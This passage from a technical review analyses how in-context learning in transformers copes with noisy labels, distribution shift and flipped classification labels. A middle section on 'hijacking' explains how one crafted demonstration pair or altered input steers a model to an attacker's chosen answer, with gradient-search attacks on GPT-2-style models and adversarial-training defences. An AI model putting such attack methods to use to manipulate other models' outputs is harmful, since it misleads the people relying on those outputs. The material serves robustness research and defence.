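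The same function is wrong at other noise levels. For σ = 2 it gives 0.35 instead of 0.2, and for σ = 4 it gives −0.25, which reverses the sign of the fit. The trained networks had more layers, but when trained on σ ∈ {1, 3}, the unrestricted ones also did worse than the diagonal ones at noise levels not used in training, despite a lower error at the two training levels.

The other number changes the step size. It adds c·yᵢ·g to each input xᵢ, where g = Σyᵢxᵢ is the direction of the first gradient step. When the next layer takes a gradient step with these inputs, the result is

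Σyᵢ(xᵢ + c·yᵢ·g) = (1 + c·Σyᵢ²)g.

With a negative c, the network takes smaller steps on noisy prompts, much like stopping gradient descent early. Vladymyrov and colleagues drop part of the sum as small and conclude that the step size depends on the squared residuals. The full sum depends on the squared labels, which total 56 for the exact prompt in the running example and 59 for the noisy one. The two descriptions agree in later layers, because by then the label slots hold only the residuals left by earlier layers. After a good fit, the squares total 0 for the exact prompt and 3 for the noisy one.

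### One noise level for the whole prompt

The noise level in these experiments varies only between prompts, so both mechanisms adjust the fit as a whole, and neither treats a bad demonstration differently from the others.

A linear transformer of any depth makes predictions that depend on the demonstrations only through XᵀX, Xᵀy and Σyᵢ², because each layer's matrix consists of sums of products over the demonstrations. Two prompts that agree on these three quantities therefore get the same answer to every query, even if only one of them contains corrupted labels.

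For example, suppose a prompt has ten demonstrations, all with input 1. Nine labels are 2 and one is 12, so the labels sum to 30 and their squares to 180. Five labels of 6 and five of 0 would give the same sums. A linear transformer makes the same prediction for both prompts, although most people would conclude from the first that the slope is 2 and one label is wrong.

Standard transformers are not limited in this way, because the softmax and the feed-forward layers can treat an unusual token differently from the rest.

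### Clean training and noisy tests

Cheng and colleagues tested standard 12-layer transformers in 20 dimensions on six kinds of label noise. With fewer than 20 demonstrations, the transformer's error was close to that of least squares. Near 20 demonstrations, the error of least squares peaked while the transformer's kept falling. In an earlier test by Garg and colleagues, both errors peaked.

For each kind of noise, Cheng and colleagues estimated the threshold σ up to which the transformer does about as well as it does without noise. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated σ at which each kind of noise would harm a least-squares fit as much as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.45.

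| Label noise | Estimated threshold for σ | Equivalent σ for least squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Uniform | 1.10 | 0.45 or less |
| Exponential | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Poisson | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Multiplicative | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.22 | depends on the size of the errors |

Exponential and Poisson noise raise the labels by σ and σ² on average, although Cheng and colleagues class them as symmetric. The offset acts as extra noise, so exponential noise does twice as much harm to a least-squares fit as Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. That roughly accounts for its lower threshold. The threshold for multiplicative noise is low partly because σ is relative to the size of the label. This noise multiplies each label by 1 + ε, and a typical label in 20 dimensions has a magnitude of about 4.5, so σ = 0.23 means a typical error of about 1.

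The threshold for uniform noise is hard to explain. The average error of a least-squares fit depends on the variance of the noise, not the shape of its distribution, so a model that behaved like least squares would tolerate uniform and Gaussian noise of the same variance equally well. Either the transformer responds differently to the two, or the thresholds are imprecise. The thresholds can't be based on Cheng and colleagues' success criterion, a squared error of at most 0.5 after dividing by d, because least squares with 40 demonstrations stays below 0.5 until σ reaches about 3.

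Salt-and-pepper noise changes a fraction p of the labels by fixed amounts and leaves the rest exact, with σ = √(2p). A threshold of 0.22 therefore means that about 2.4% of the labels are wrong. On this noise and multiplicative noise, the transformer did worse than the baselines and worse than always predicting zero. Of the six noise types, salt-and-pepper noise is the closest to a prompt with a few corrupted demonstrations.

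An additional test seemed to give the opposite result. Cheng and colleagues added Poisson errors, with magnitudes from 0.1 to 100, to between 1 and 16 labels in a prompt. The transformer was more stable than the baselines, especially when the errors were large. However, one error of 100 among 40 demonstrations gives least squares an average squared error of about 13 on the same scale, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Because the final normalisation caps its predictions, the transformer can beat least squares here without identifying the bad labels.

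Cheng and colleagues trained models with Gaussian label noise of σ between 0.2 and 1 and tested each model across the same range. When the test noise was above 0.5, models trained on noisy labels clearly outperformed those trained on clean or nearly clean ones. On clean prompts, training with more noise did little harm to the two larger models but noticeably hurt the smallest, which had three layers.

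Ridge regression with a penalty matched to the training noise would produce a similar pattern. For σ = 1 in 20 dimensions, the ideal ridge fit has a squared error of about 0.2 on the same scale with 20 demonstrations, while the expected error of OLS is infinite. With 40 demonstrations, the error is 0.046 for ridge and 0.053 for OLS, so ridge helps most near n = d.

### Skewed and heavy-tailed noise

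*Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) points out that least squares is not the best method for non-Gaussian noise, so a transformer outperforming it proves little. Scoring by squared error may also favour a transformer trained on that loss.

One study tested 12-layer transformers on Bernoulli, exponential, gamma, Poisson and Student-t noise. Its baselines included ℓ1 regression, which minimises the sum of absolute errors and, like a median, is less sensitive to extreme labels than least squares. The study reports that the transformer matched or beat the baselines in nearly every case.

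The same objection applies to these baselines. Cao and colleagues describe ℓ1 regression as the maximum-likelihood method for exponential noise, but their derivation omits the condition that such noise is never negative. Take the pairs (1, 2.3), (2, 4.1) and (3, 7.2), with a true slope of 2. The maximum-likelihood slope is 2.05, the largest that keeps every error at or above zero, while ℓ1 regression gives a slope between 2.3 and 2.4.

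None of the baselines has an intercept either, although four of the five kinds of noise raise the labels on average. A transformer trained on such noise can learn to subtract the average increase. The table compares how much this subtraction alone would reduce the error of a least-squares fit with the lead that Cao and colleagues report for the transformer.

| Noise | Reduction in least-squares error | Transformer's reported lead |
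| --- | --- | --- |
| Bernoulli, p = 0.25 | 1.3 times | slight |
| Exponential, any rate | 2 times | clear in the main test once n slightly exceeds d |
| Poisson, mean 0.5, 2 and 3 | 1.5, 3 and 4 times | none at 0.5, then growing |
| Gamma, shape 2, 3 and 4 | 3, 4 and 5 times | grows with the shape |

Across Poisson means and gamma shapes, the transformer's lead over the baselines grows as subtracting a constant becomes more useful. Much of its advantage may therefore come from having learned that constant, and an intercept would have let the baselines do the same.

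Cao and colleagues conclude that the transformer adapts its effective loss to the noise in the prompt, even though they trained it on squared error. That claim is hard to assess because they also say, when reporting their noise results, that they trained and evaluated the models with ℓ1 loss.

Student-t noise is the most informative test because it is symmetric around zero, so an offset can't explain the result. A Student-t error is a Gaussian error with random variance. When these errors are independent, the noise level varies from one demonstration to the next, unlike in the mixed-noise experiments. With two degrees of freedom, where the variance is infinite, least squares and ridge regression did not improve with more demonstrations, while the transformer improved clearly and one of the ℓ1 solvers improved somewhat. This is good evidence that a standard transformer can learn to limit the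 influence of extreme labels.

With three degrees of freedom, the variance is finite and the transformer only matched the baselines. A fit suited to this noise would have about half the error of least squares if there were many more demonstrations than dimensions. The training prompts had only about twice as many, so such a fit may have had little advantage.

Cao and colleagues also tested inputs that were each partly a copy of the one before, with a correlation of up to 0.8, and the transformer closely tracked OLS throughout. We would expect this because, with Gaussian weights and noise, the ideal prediction is the same ridge fit however the inputs arise, so using the dependence between inputs can't improve it. The result shows that the transformer is stable, but it doesn't support their conclusion that transformers are much less sensitive to the inputs than linear methods.

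### Noise the model has not seen

How to interpret these results depends on whether the test noise resembled the training noise. Cao and colleagues say they trained and tested each model on the same distribution when they varied the inputs, but they don't say this for the noise. The pattern of offsets suggests that they did, since a model trained on zero-mean noise would be unlikely to learn to subtract an average. If so, their tests show that a transformer can learn to handle a kind of noise by training on it, but not that it can recognise an unfamiliar kind from the prompt.

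Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, tested unfamiliar noise levels directly. They trained a transformer in 8 dimensions to output a prediction ŷ together with an estimate σ̂ of its typical error, using the loss

log σ̂ + (y − ŷ)²/(2σ̂²).

For an error of a given size, this loss is lowest when σ̂ equals that size. In these data, the spread of the weights is proportional to the noise, so the best ridge penalty is 1 at every noise level. An accurate σ̂ is therefore evidence that the model has estimated the noise, but an accurate prediction is not.

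On noise levels like those in training, which cluster around 1, the model came close to the Bayes-optimal noise estimate σ̂. Liu and colleagues then shifted the typical level to 0.5, 2 or 4. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution adjusts slowly to a new level because its prior has as much weight as 40 demonstrations. When the true level is 4, it still estimates about 3.6 after 100 demonstrations. The transformers deviated from this predictor, and they deviated more for larger shifts. A model trained on 65,536 different tasks deviated less than one trained on 4,096. Panwar and colleagues found close agreement with the Bayesian answer, but on prompts like those in training.

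Models trained on prompts with at most 44 demonstrations gave much worse noise estimates on longer prompts if their tokens included position numbers. Without position numbers, the estimates stayed close to optimal.

There is a theoretical guarantee for some shifts. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, bound the excess error on a new distribution of tasks by

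4R√((χ² + 1)·E) + 2B.

Here R bounds the size of the true function's values, E is the trained model's gap from the Bayes-optimal predictor on the pretraining distribution, and B is that predictor's own error on the new tasks. The χ² divergence measures how much the new distribution favours tasks that were rare in pretraining. For example, if the training noise is uniform between 0 and 5 and the test noise is uniform between 4 and 5, then χ² + 1 is 5, and the first term grows by a factor of only 2.2. If the test noise can exceed 5, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

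Between these extremes, the bound can hold without being useful. For Liu and colleagues' largest shift, the divergence is finite but above 10¹⁶, so the model would have to match the Bayes-optimal predictor almost perfectly in training for the bound to be useful. Ma and colleagues' own experiments used milder shifts, on curves of varying smoothness, and the error barely changed.

Even with exact labels, transformers can fail to fit the demonstrations when the inputs come from outside the training distribution. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained transformers on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space, then tested them on inputs from the whole space with up to 40 demonstrations. OLS recovers the rule once it has 20 demonstrations, but the transformers failed to recover it.

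## How far can one adversarial demonstration move the prediction?

A hijacking attack, unlike noise or a second rule, tries to make the model give a chosen answer to a known query. The average bias from a second rule depends on the fraction of corrupted pairs, so one bad pair in 40 would cause little bias. An attacker can move the prediction much further with one pair by choosing its input and label to suit the query.

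### One pair can produce any answer from a single layer

For a trained linear attention layer the argument is short. The prediction is a sum in which each demonstration contributes

(1/n) · yᵢ · xᵢ·(W x_query).

A single pair can contribute any number to the prediction, so an attacker can use one pair to cancel the others and produce any answer. In the running example, each pair contributes 5xᵢyᵢ/14 to the answer for a query of 5, and the contributions sum to 10. Changing the label of (3, 6) to −10/3 makes the answer 0, and changing it to 90 makes the answer 100.

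Anwar and colleagues prove this as a theorem. The attacker may replace any one pair, either by taking an ordinary random input and solving for the label or by taking any nonzero label and solving for the input. Both attacks work with probability one, throughout training and at its end, because W is never zero. The layer is vulnerable because it cannot detect an outlier and leave it out of the sum.

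The theorem says nothing about how extreme the altered pair must be, but the formula does. With n = N = 40, d = 20 and unit-variance inputs, W is 0.656 times the identity, and 40/0.656 is 61. To shift the prediction by s, the altered pair must therefore satisfy

y · (x·x_query) ≈ 61s.

Labels in this setup have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, and a random input has an inner product of about the same size with the query. With a random input, the attacker needs a label about 61/4.5 ≈ 14 standard deviations from the mean to shift the prediction by one standard deviation. If the input has ordinary length but points in the same direction as the query, the inner product is 20, and a label 3 standard deviations from the mean is enough.

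The table compares these required changes with those for least squares, which follow from the leverage formulas. Each entry is the change that typically shifts the prediction by one standard deviation of the labels.

| What the attacker changes | One trained linear layer | OLS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One label, random input | 14 standard deviations | 6 |
| One label, input aligned with the query | 3 | 2 |
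| Seven labels, random inputs | 2 each | 0.9 each |
| One input, ordinary label | aligned with the query, 3 times normal length | ordinary length, in a well-chosen direction |

By this measure, OLS is easier to hijack than the single layer, whose shrinkage weakens the effect of every label, clean or corrupted. But if the attacker may change only one input, the shift in the OLS prediction is capped at roughly three standard deviations in this setup, because an input with a very large norm forces the fit to be almost zero in its direction. The layer's prediction grows indefinitely with the input.

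Longer prompts make an attack with one pair harder. With 400 demonstrations instead of 40, the attacker needs a label ten times as extreme to shift the single layer's prediction by the same amount. But if the attacker controls k pairs, each has to supply only 1/k of the shift, so how extreme each label must be depends on k/n, the fraction of the demonstrations the attacker controls. An attacker who controls a tenth of the prompt needs equally extreme labels at any prompt length.

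### Attacks on deeper transformers

Standard transformers have no formula that can be solved for the attack, so Anwar and colleagues searched for attacks with gradients. They trained GPT-2-style models with Garg and colleagues' training procedure, in 20 dimensions with 40 demonstrations. The main model had 8 layers and 6.4 million parameters. For each attack, they picked k demonstration pairs at random, set the values under attack to zero, and took 100 gradient steps to move the model's output toward the target.

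The target mixed the right answer with the answer from a weight vector perpendicular to w. A parameter α set the proportions, from near 0 (almost the right answer) to 1 (entirely the wrong answer). As they describe it, the perpendicular vector has length 20, over four times the typical length of w, so at α = 1 the targets often lie far outside the usual range of labels. They scored each attack by its targeted error, the squared distance between the model's output and the target, averaged over 1,000 prompts and three training seeds.

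Changing one input was enough to bring the output very close to the target. Changing only labels generally required several pairs to get that close. Changing both the input and the label worked slightly better than changing the input alone, mainly when the attacker had only one pair.

Altering a demonstration's input is powerful because it affects both the direction in which the pair shifts the fit and how wrong the label is. The correct label for an input of ordinary length can be anywhere between −20 and 20, so changing the input can make the existing label very wrong. An attacker who can change only the label is limited to the inputs already in the prompt.

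It is less clear that the deep model resists altered labels better than the single layer does. For the single layer, Anwar and colleagues solved exactly for the label they needed, however extreme, but for the deep model they stopped searching after 100 steps. Stopping early can make a predictor look more resistant than it is, and this probably happened in their attack on OLS. The OLS prediction is linear in each label, so altering one label can nearly always produce any answer, yet their one-label attack was much less successful than their one-input attack. They used 1,000 steps of size 0.01. If the search treats each prompt separately, that many steps typically close about 40% of the gap to the target with one label and nearly all of it with seven.

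Final normalisation caps a deep model's output, which could also prevent a label attack from reaching some targets, though it did not stop the attacks on inputs.

Anwar and colleagues also varied model depth and found that adding layers did not consistently improve robustness. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for classification, with a theorem showing that deeper models, and models trained on longer prompts, are harder to hijack.

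Prompt length affected robustness as the single-layer formula predicts. Among 8-layer models, those with longer prompts were more robust when the number of altered pairs was fixed, but robustness was about the same at every length when the proportion was fixed. Each model was trained at the length it was tested on, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a user adds demonstrations to a prompt for an existing model.

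### Training on attacked prompts

Adversarial training puts attacked prompts into the training data, with the right answer as the target. Anwar and colleagues generated the attacks against the model as it trained, altering 1 or 3 pairs per prompt and using only 5 gradient steps per attack to save time. They tried adversarial training from scratch for 500,000 steps, and as fine-tuning for 100,000 steps after ordinary training. Both gave nearly the same robustness, so fine-tuning, which took less compute, was enough.

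The models became much more robust to the kind of attack they had trained on, and somewhat more robust to other kinds. Training on altered inputs helped greatly against joint attacks, as we would expect, since 20 of the 21 numbers in a pair belong to the input. Models trained on 3 altered pairs also resisted attacks on 7, especially if they had trained on altered inputs or whole pairs.

Training on altered inputs or whole pairs reduced accuracy on clean prompts very slightly, while training on altered labels reduced it moderately. One plausible reason is that an altered input often looks unusual by itself, while an altered label on an ordinary input is wrong only in relation to the other pairs. A model that learns to give suspicious labels less weight may sometimes do the same to correct ones.

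This error is avoidable, at least at full prompt length. With 40 pairs in 20 dimensions, the subset search that recovers w from a prompt with two rules also works against an adversary who alters up to 10 pairs, because w still fits at least 30 pairs and a wrong rule fits at most 29 (the 10 altered pairs and 19 clean ones). That search is slow, but with 3 altered labels, minimising the sum of absolute errors would usually find w quickly. On shorter prompts, where the clean pairs barely determine w, some error may be unavoidable.

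A single linear layer gains much less from adversarial training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, derive the result for an attacker who may shift the inputs of the last M demonstrations by a distance of at most r each. The labels stay as they were. They replace the training loss with an upper bound that they can minimise exactly. With N clean pairs before the M altered ones and unit-variance inputs, the trained layer is c times the identity, where

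1/c = (N + M + d + 1)/(N + M) + r²dM²/(N + M)².

With M = 0, c is N/(N + d + 1), which is 0.656 for prompts of 40 pairs in 20 dimensions. If r equals the typical length of an input, c falls to about 0.26 when M = 3 and to 0.07 when M = 7. The layer can limit the damage only by shrinking every prediction, so its error on clean prompts rises from 0.34‖w‖² when M = 0 to 0.58‖w‖² when M = 3 and 0.86‖w‖² when M = 7. A model that always predicts zero has an error of ‖w‖².

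They also prove that the error under attack stays at the same order if the number of altered pairs in training grows only as the square root of the number at test time. This result resembles the step from 3 to 7 pairs in the GPT-2-style models but only weakly supports it. For unit-variance inputs, their bound is never below 2d, while a model that always answers zero has an error of d/2 on the same scale under any attack. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish useful robustness from always answering zero. The 8-layer models kept most of their clean accuracy, so they must have learned something other than shrinkage, though nobody has identified what.

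The trained models may also resist fewer attacks than these results suggest. Anwar and colleagues tested them with a longer run of the same kind of search used in training, and a stronger search might find attacks that work. Kumano (2026) notes in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that many defences in image classification failed against better attacks, although adversarial training has been one of the more reliable ones.

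Kumano's own results concern telling two Gaussian clusters apart when an attacker leaves the demonstrations alone and shifts the query by a limited distance. Kumano proves that a deep enough linear transformer with adversarial training approaches the lowest possible error under attack on new tasks, while the same model with standard training does not, even with unlimited data. The robust model can be less accurate on clean queries, also with unlimited data. This loss of accuracy is inherent in the best robust rule for this task, but not in the best robust rule for regression with exact labels and enough clean pairs.

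### Attacks built for another model

If two models compute the same function of the prompt, an attack that makes one output a chosen number will make the other output it too. Anwar and colleagues used this to test the usual accounts of what trained transformers compute.

Anwar and colleagues first applied the exact attacks for a single linear layer to other models. The attacks worked on single-layer linear transformers they had trained in the ordinary way, with targeted error near zero for every α. On GPT-2-style models of various depths, the same prompts caused large errors but did not move the outputs to the target. The researchers conclude that these models do not make predictions by taking one step of gradient descent.

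That conclusion is sound, but least squares would also have missed the target. The label attack typically needs a label 14 standard deviations out to shift the layer's prediction by one standard deviation, and the same label would shift the OLS prediction by about 2.2. The input attack pairs an ordinary label with an input that points the same way as the query and is about three times as long. OLS fits this pair almost exactly, so it predicts roughly a third of the pair's label for the query, whatever the attacker's target. The test is therefore evidence against one gradient step, which was already a poor description of deep models, but it provides little evidence about OLS.

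Their second test addresses OLS directly. They attacked OLS, altering 3 inputs or 7 labels, and compared its predictions on the attacked prompts with those of the transformers. Then they attacked the transformers and made the same comparison. The results were mixed:

- The further the target was from the right answer, the more the predictions differed.
- On prompts built to fool OLS by altering inputs, some transformers gave answers similar to those of OLS and others did not.
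- On prompts built to fool a transformer by altering inputs, the differences were much larger.
- With altered labels, the direction of the attack mattered only for the models with 12 and 16 layers. The 16-layer model behaved unlike the others throughout.

Anwar and colleagues take the larger differences in the third case as a sign that transformers have weaknesses that OLS lacks. This is probably right, but the test exaggerates the typical difference. Suppose a transformer computes OLS plus a small error that varies from prompt to prompt. An attacker who follows the transformer's gradients will look for prompts where this error is large, because they make the target easiest to reach, so the test compares the two on prompts where they differ most.

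The third test checked whether attacks on one transformer also worked on others. Models of 3 or 6 layers trained from different random seeds were vulnerable to the same attacks. Attacks transferred less well between larger models, and attacks on large models also transferred poorly to models of other depths. Large models with the same architecture and training recipe can therefore do equally well on ordinary prompts but respond differently to corrupted ones.

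The training data help explain this. When a training prompt has more than 20 exact pairs in 20 dimensions, many methods find the weight vector w that fits them all. With 40 pairs, for example, OLS on all the pairs, a fit to the first 20 and a fit that minimises absolute errors all return exactly w. If an attacker changes the label of the 30th pair, the OLS estimate changes, the fit to the first 20 doesn't, and the absolute-error fit usually doesn't either. Training on clean prompts never favours one of these methods over another, so the model's response to an inconsistent prompt depends on chance and the architecture.

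In Garg and colleagues' tests with moderate label noise, the transformer resembled OLS more than the other methods, but the hijacking results suggest that it resembles OLS less as prompts become more extreme. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) independently supports this. It found that the accuracy of a 12-layer transformer trained on 20 exact pairs in 5 dimensions broke down on label distributions it had not seen, while gradient descent remained accurate.

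The least-squares account therefore predicts the average effect of mildly corrupted demonstrations reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how a particular large model will respond to a prompt designed to fool it. The transfer tests don't show why. As Anwar and colleagues acknowledge, two models may run different algorithms, or the same algorithm with different parameters that matter only on unusual prompts.

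### Guarantees when the tasks themselves shift

Two theoretical results give a different kind of robustness guarantee, against an adversary who changes the distribution of test tasks instead of individual demonstrations. The bound from Ma and colleagues, which grows with the χ² divergence between pretraining and test tasks, is part of a larger optimality theorem about a transformer pretrained on a mixture of easy and hard regression problems, where smoother functions are easier. For functions of one variable with smoothness s, the best possible squared error shrinks as n^(−2s/(2s + 1)), which is n^(−2/3) when s = 1 and n^(−4/5) when s = 2. Ma and colleagues prove that one large, well-trained transformer achieves the best rate at each level of difficulty without the level being given as input.

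The guarantee holds for every test distribution within a fixed χ² divergence of the pretraining distribution, because a large enough model with enough pretraining data makes the part of the bound that contains the divergence arbitrarily small. Even a method that knew the test distribution in advance provably could not achieve a faster rate.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, measure the shift by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the test weight vectors to turn one distribution into the other. If every weight vector moves by the same vector of length 2, the distance is 2. For a layer of linear attention, they bound the worst error over all distributions within distance ρ by the error without a shift plus

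C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N,

and a remainder of order 1/N. Here m is the dimension of each attention head and N is the number of demonstrations. From this they conclude that the largest shift a model can tolerate grows as √m, and that the number of extra demonstrations needed to offset a shift grows as ρ².

The link to model size rests on the hard-to-accept assumption that the trained layer computes ridge regression exactly. A single linear attention layer can't do this, because it never inverts the prompt's XᵀX. If a model did compute ridge regression exactly, its predictions would be the same for every head dimension m, so m could not affect its robustness. The factor √(d/m) comes from a separate scaling assumption, not from the ridge formula. Zhang, Zhang and Liu checked their derivations in the proof assistant Lean, which verifies that the results follow from the assumptions but not that attention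 layers satisfy them.

The paper's simulations found that the tolerable shift grew almost as √m, with a fitted exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.5. However, its direct check of the bound simulates ridge regression, which has no attention heads, so the agreement is weak evidence about trained transformers. The relation may still hold for other reasons, but Anwar and colleagues found no benefit from adding layers to their regression models, and their attacks on those models test robustness to corrupted demonstrations more directly.

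Neither theorem covers hijacking. Both assume that the demonstrations in a prompt are independent draws that follow the same rule as the query, and that only the mix of rules changes between training and testing. An attacker who changes one pair based on the query breaks the first assumption, even if the other 39 pairs come from the training distribution.

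## Why can classification survive flipped labels?

Corrupted labels do less damage when a model only has to choose between two classes. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the true class is the sign of w·x, and the model answers with the sign of its output. The answer is then correct even if the output is too close to zero, as long as its sign is right.

### Random flips shrink the fit without turning it

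As in regression, flipping each label with probability p multiplies the average fit by 1 − 2p and does not change its direction. This holds for least squares, ridge regression and a plain average of the yᵢxᵢ. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that, with unlimited data, these methods classify clean points equally well with and without random flips, for any p below one half.

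If the true slope is 2 and each label is flipped with probability p = 1/4, the average slope is 1. For a query of 5, a regression model then predicts 5 on average instead of 10, but a classifier predicts +1 in both cases.

The argument is about averages, so a single prompt can still give a slope with the wrong sign. In the running example, flipping only the label of (3, 6) makes the slope −0.57. Flips also shrink the average slope while the scatter around it stays about the same size, so the scatter reverses the sign more often.

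A simple model shows how much this costs. Frei and Vardi (2025), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, draw the inputs from two clusters centred at μ and −μ, so that x = yμ + z, where z is standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions. The length of μ is the signal strength R. If a share p of the n labels is wrong, the average of the yᵢxᵢ is distributed as

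(1 − 2p)μ + z/√n.

Dividing by 1 − 2p changes no signs and gives μ + z/√((1 − 2p)²n), which is the average for a clean prompt of (1 − 2p)²n demonstrations. For a classifier that uses this average, flipping a quarter of the labels is as bad as discarding three quarters of the demonstrations, and flipping 40% is as bad as discarding 96%.

The table gives the approximate accuracy of this classifier on new clean points for R = 3.

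| Dimension | 20 clean | 20, a quarter flipped | 400 clean | 400, a quarter flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 99.7% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 94% | 80% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 71% | 61% | 97% | 88% |

In high dimension, noise can pull the fit away from μ in more directions, so flips hurt more and the prompt has to be longer to make up for them. Very short prompts can also contain more wrong labels than right ones. With five demonstrations and p = 1/4, this happens in about one prompt in ten, and the fit then tends to point the wrong way.

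### Logistic regression lacks the guarantee

Some linear classifiers lack this protection. Logistic regression and the support vector machine choose w by minimising a loss that grows with the confidence of a mistake. The more confidently w classifies a point, the more loss a flipped copy of that point adds, so the fit may turn w to lower its confidence on a few outlying points and misclassify others as a result. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that random flips at any nonzero rate can reduce such methods to guessing, even on data that a line separates perfectly.

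Van Rooyen and colleagues drew 800 training labels from an example with three points, all of class +1, and flipped some at random. The support vector machine's average error was 15% with 10% of the labels flipped and 42% with 40% flipped. A classifier that averages the yᵢxᵢ made no errors in either case. They also prove that a strong enough ridge penalty makes the support vector machine identical to the averaging classifier.

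The estimator a transformer implements therefore matters for classification too. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that some L-layer transformers with softmax attention carry out exactly L normalised gradient steps of logistic regression. A first step from w = 0 points along the average of the yᵢxᵢ, so a one-layer network of this kind that starts at w = 0 would have this protection against flipped labels. Later steps depend on how confident the current fit is, so the guarantee no longer applies.

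### What one trained attention layer does

Frei and Vardi study a linear attention layer trained from scratch on random classification tasks. As in the regression analysis, the layer computes its output by averaging the yᵢxᵢ, then multiplying the result by a trained matrix W and by the query. Each training task has a new random μ, and all the training labels are correct. Gradient descent on the logistic loss makes W converge in direction to the smallest matrix that classifies every training query with a fixed margin.

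Their theorem for noise in unit-variance directions needs three things from the training data:

- The signal R must be well above √d, so the training tasks are very easy.
- The dimension must be large compared with a power of the logarithm of the number of tasks.
- The number of tasks should be of order d for the best result, though roughly √d can be enough when the test prompts are long and their signal is strong.

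The length of the training prompts hardly matters, and one demonstration per task is enough. Under these conditions W has about the same trace and overall size as a multiple of the identity, so the layer behaves much like the averaging classifier.

The signal can be far weaker at test time than in training, and a share p of the labels may be flipped at random. The theorem bounds the error by p plus terms that shrink exponentially in n, √d, R and √n·R²/√d. The bound includes p because the label used to score the query can also be flipped, so even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong that often. The term in n covers prompts in which too many labels happen to be flipped. The last term is the dimension effect in the table above, where n has to grow in proportion to d when the signal is weak.

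The layer never saw a wrong label in training, so it cannot have learned to look for them. Its tolerance comes from averaging.

### Memorising the wrong labels

Frei and Vardi also show that the layer can repeat the wrong labels in its prompt and still classify new points almost as well as possible, which they call "benign overfitting in-context". To test whether the layer repeats the labels, they give it one of its own demonstrations as the query and check whether the answer matches the label in the prompt.

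If W is the identity, the layer's score for the k-th demonstration, multiplied by n and by the label yₖ, is

‖xₖ‖² + Σ (yᵢxᵢ)·(yₖxₖ), summed over i ≠ k.

A positive result means the layer reproduces yₖ. Demonstration k contributes ‖xₖ‖², which is about d + R². If yₖ is wrong, the other demonstrations contribute about −(1 − 2p)nR² on average, because most of them favor the opposite label. The layer therefore reproduces the wrong label when d is large compared with nR². A new point has no ‖xₖ‖² term, so its prediction depends only on the average contribution of the demonstrations.

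The next table applies this to 20 demonstrations in 500 dimensions, 4 of them flipped, again with W equal to the identity.

| Signal R | Flipped labels reproduced | New clean points classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | nearly all | 60% |
| 5 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | almost none | nearly all |

Frei and Vardi saw the same three regimes in simulations with trained layers. They prove that, for a large constant n, benign overfitting occurs when the signal is between about d^(1/4) and d^(1/2).

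They illustrate the idea with a prompt that lists countries and their capitals but gives Glasgow for the UK. A model that overfits benignly would repeat Glasgow for the UK but answer Ottawa for Canada. Good accuracy on new queries therefore doesn't show that a model has recognised the bad demonstrations.

### Training on flipped labels

Frei and Vardi left open what happens when the training prompts also contain wrong labels, because the margin condition that defines W may then have no solution. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, trained the same kind of layer on flipped labels, mostly with 20 demonstrations and 500 to 1,500 dimensions.

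With only the context labels flipped, accuracy on new queries reached 100% at flip rates of both 20% and 40%. The test prompts were probably clean. If each of 20 demonstration labels were flipped with 40% probability, 13% of prompts would have a wrong majority and another 12% would have a tie, so no method could exceed about 81% accuracy. If the test prompts were clean, the experiment shows that flips in the training context don't spoil W, but it provides little evidence about resistance to 40% corruption at test time.

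They then flipped query labels at the same rate, which caps the measurable accuracy at 1 − p. The table compares their results with a calculation for the averaging classifier that assumes the test prompts had the same share of flips.

| Dimension | Signal R | Labels flipped | Trained layer | Averaging classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 6.45 | 30% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 7.94 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.68 |
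| 1,500 | 8.97 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 1,500 | 8.97 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,500 | 1.35 | 20% | about 0.5 | 0.53 |

Accuracy falls to chance in the last row mainly because the signal is so weak. The averaging classifier would get only about 58% right there, even on clean prompts and clean queries. In the two rows at 0.63, the trained layer does worse than plain averaging. Wrong query labels give W misleading targets during training, which probably does more harm when W has more entries to learn.

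### Softmax networks with several layers

Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, worked out how softmax transformers classify points into three classes. Their main networks had one, two or five layers, with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward parts. Trained weights are hard to interpret because many different settings compute the same function. To reduce this ambiguity, the researchers randomly shuffled the input coordinates and class labels inside every layer during training. The predictions barely changed, and the weights became regular enough to summarise with two numbers per matrix.

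In each layer, every token computes attention weights over the demonstrations, with higher weights for those whose inputs and labels are similar to its own. The token then moves its input and label toward the weighted averages of the demonstrations' inputs and labels. Demonstrations of the same class gather together, and the query, which starts without a label, moves toward the nearest group and takes on its label. This recursion reproduced the original network's class probabilities with an R² of about 0.9.

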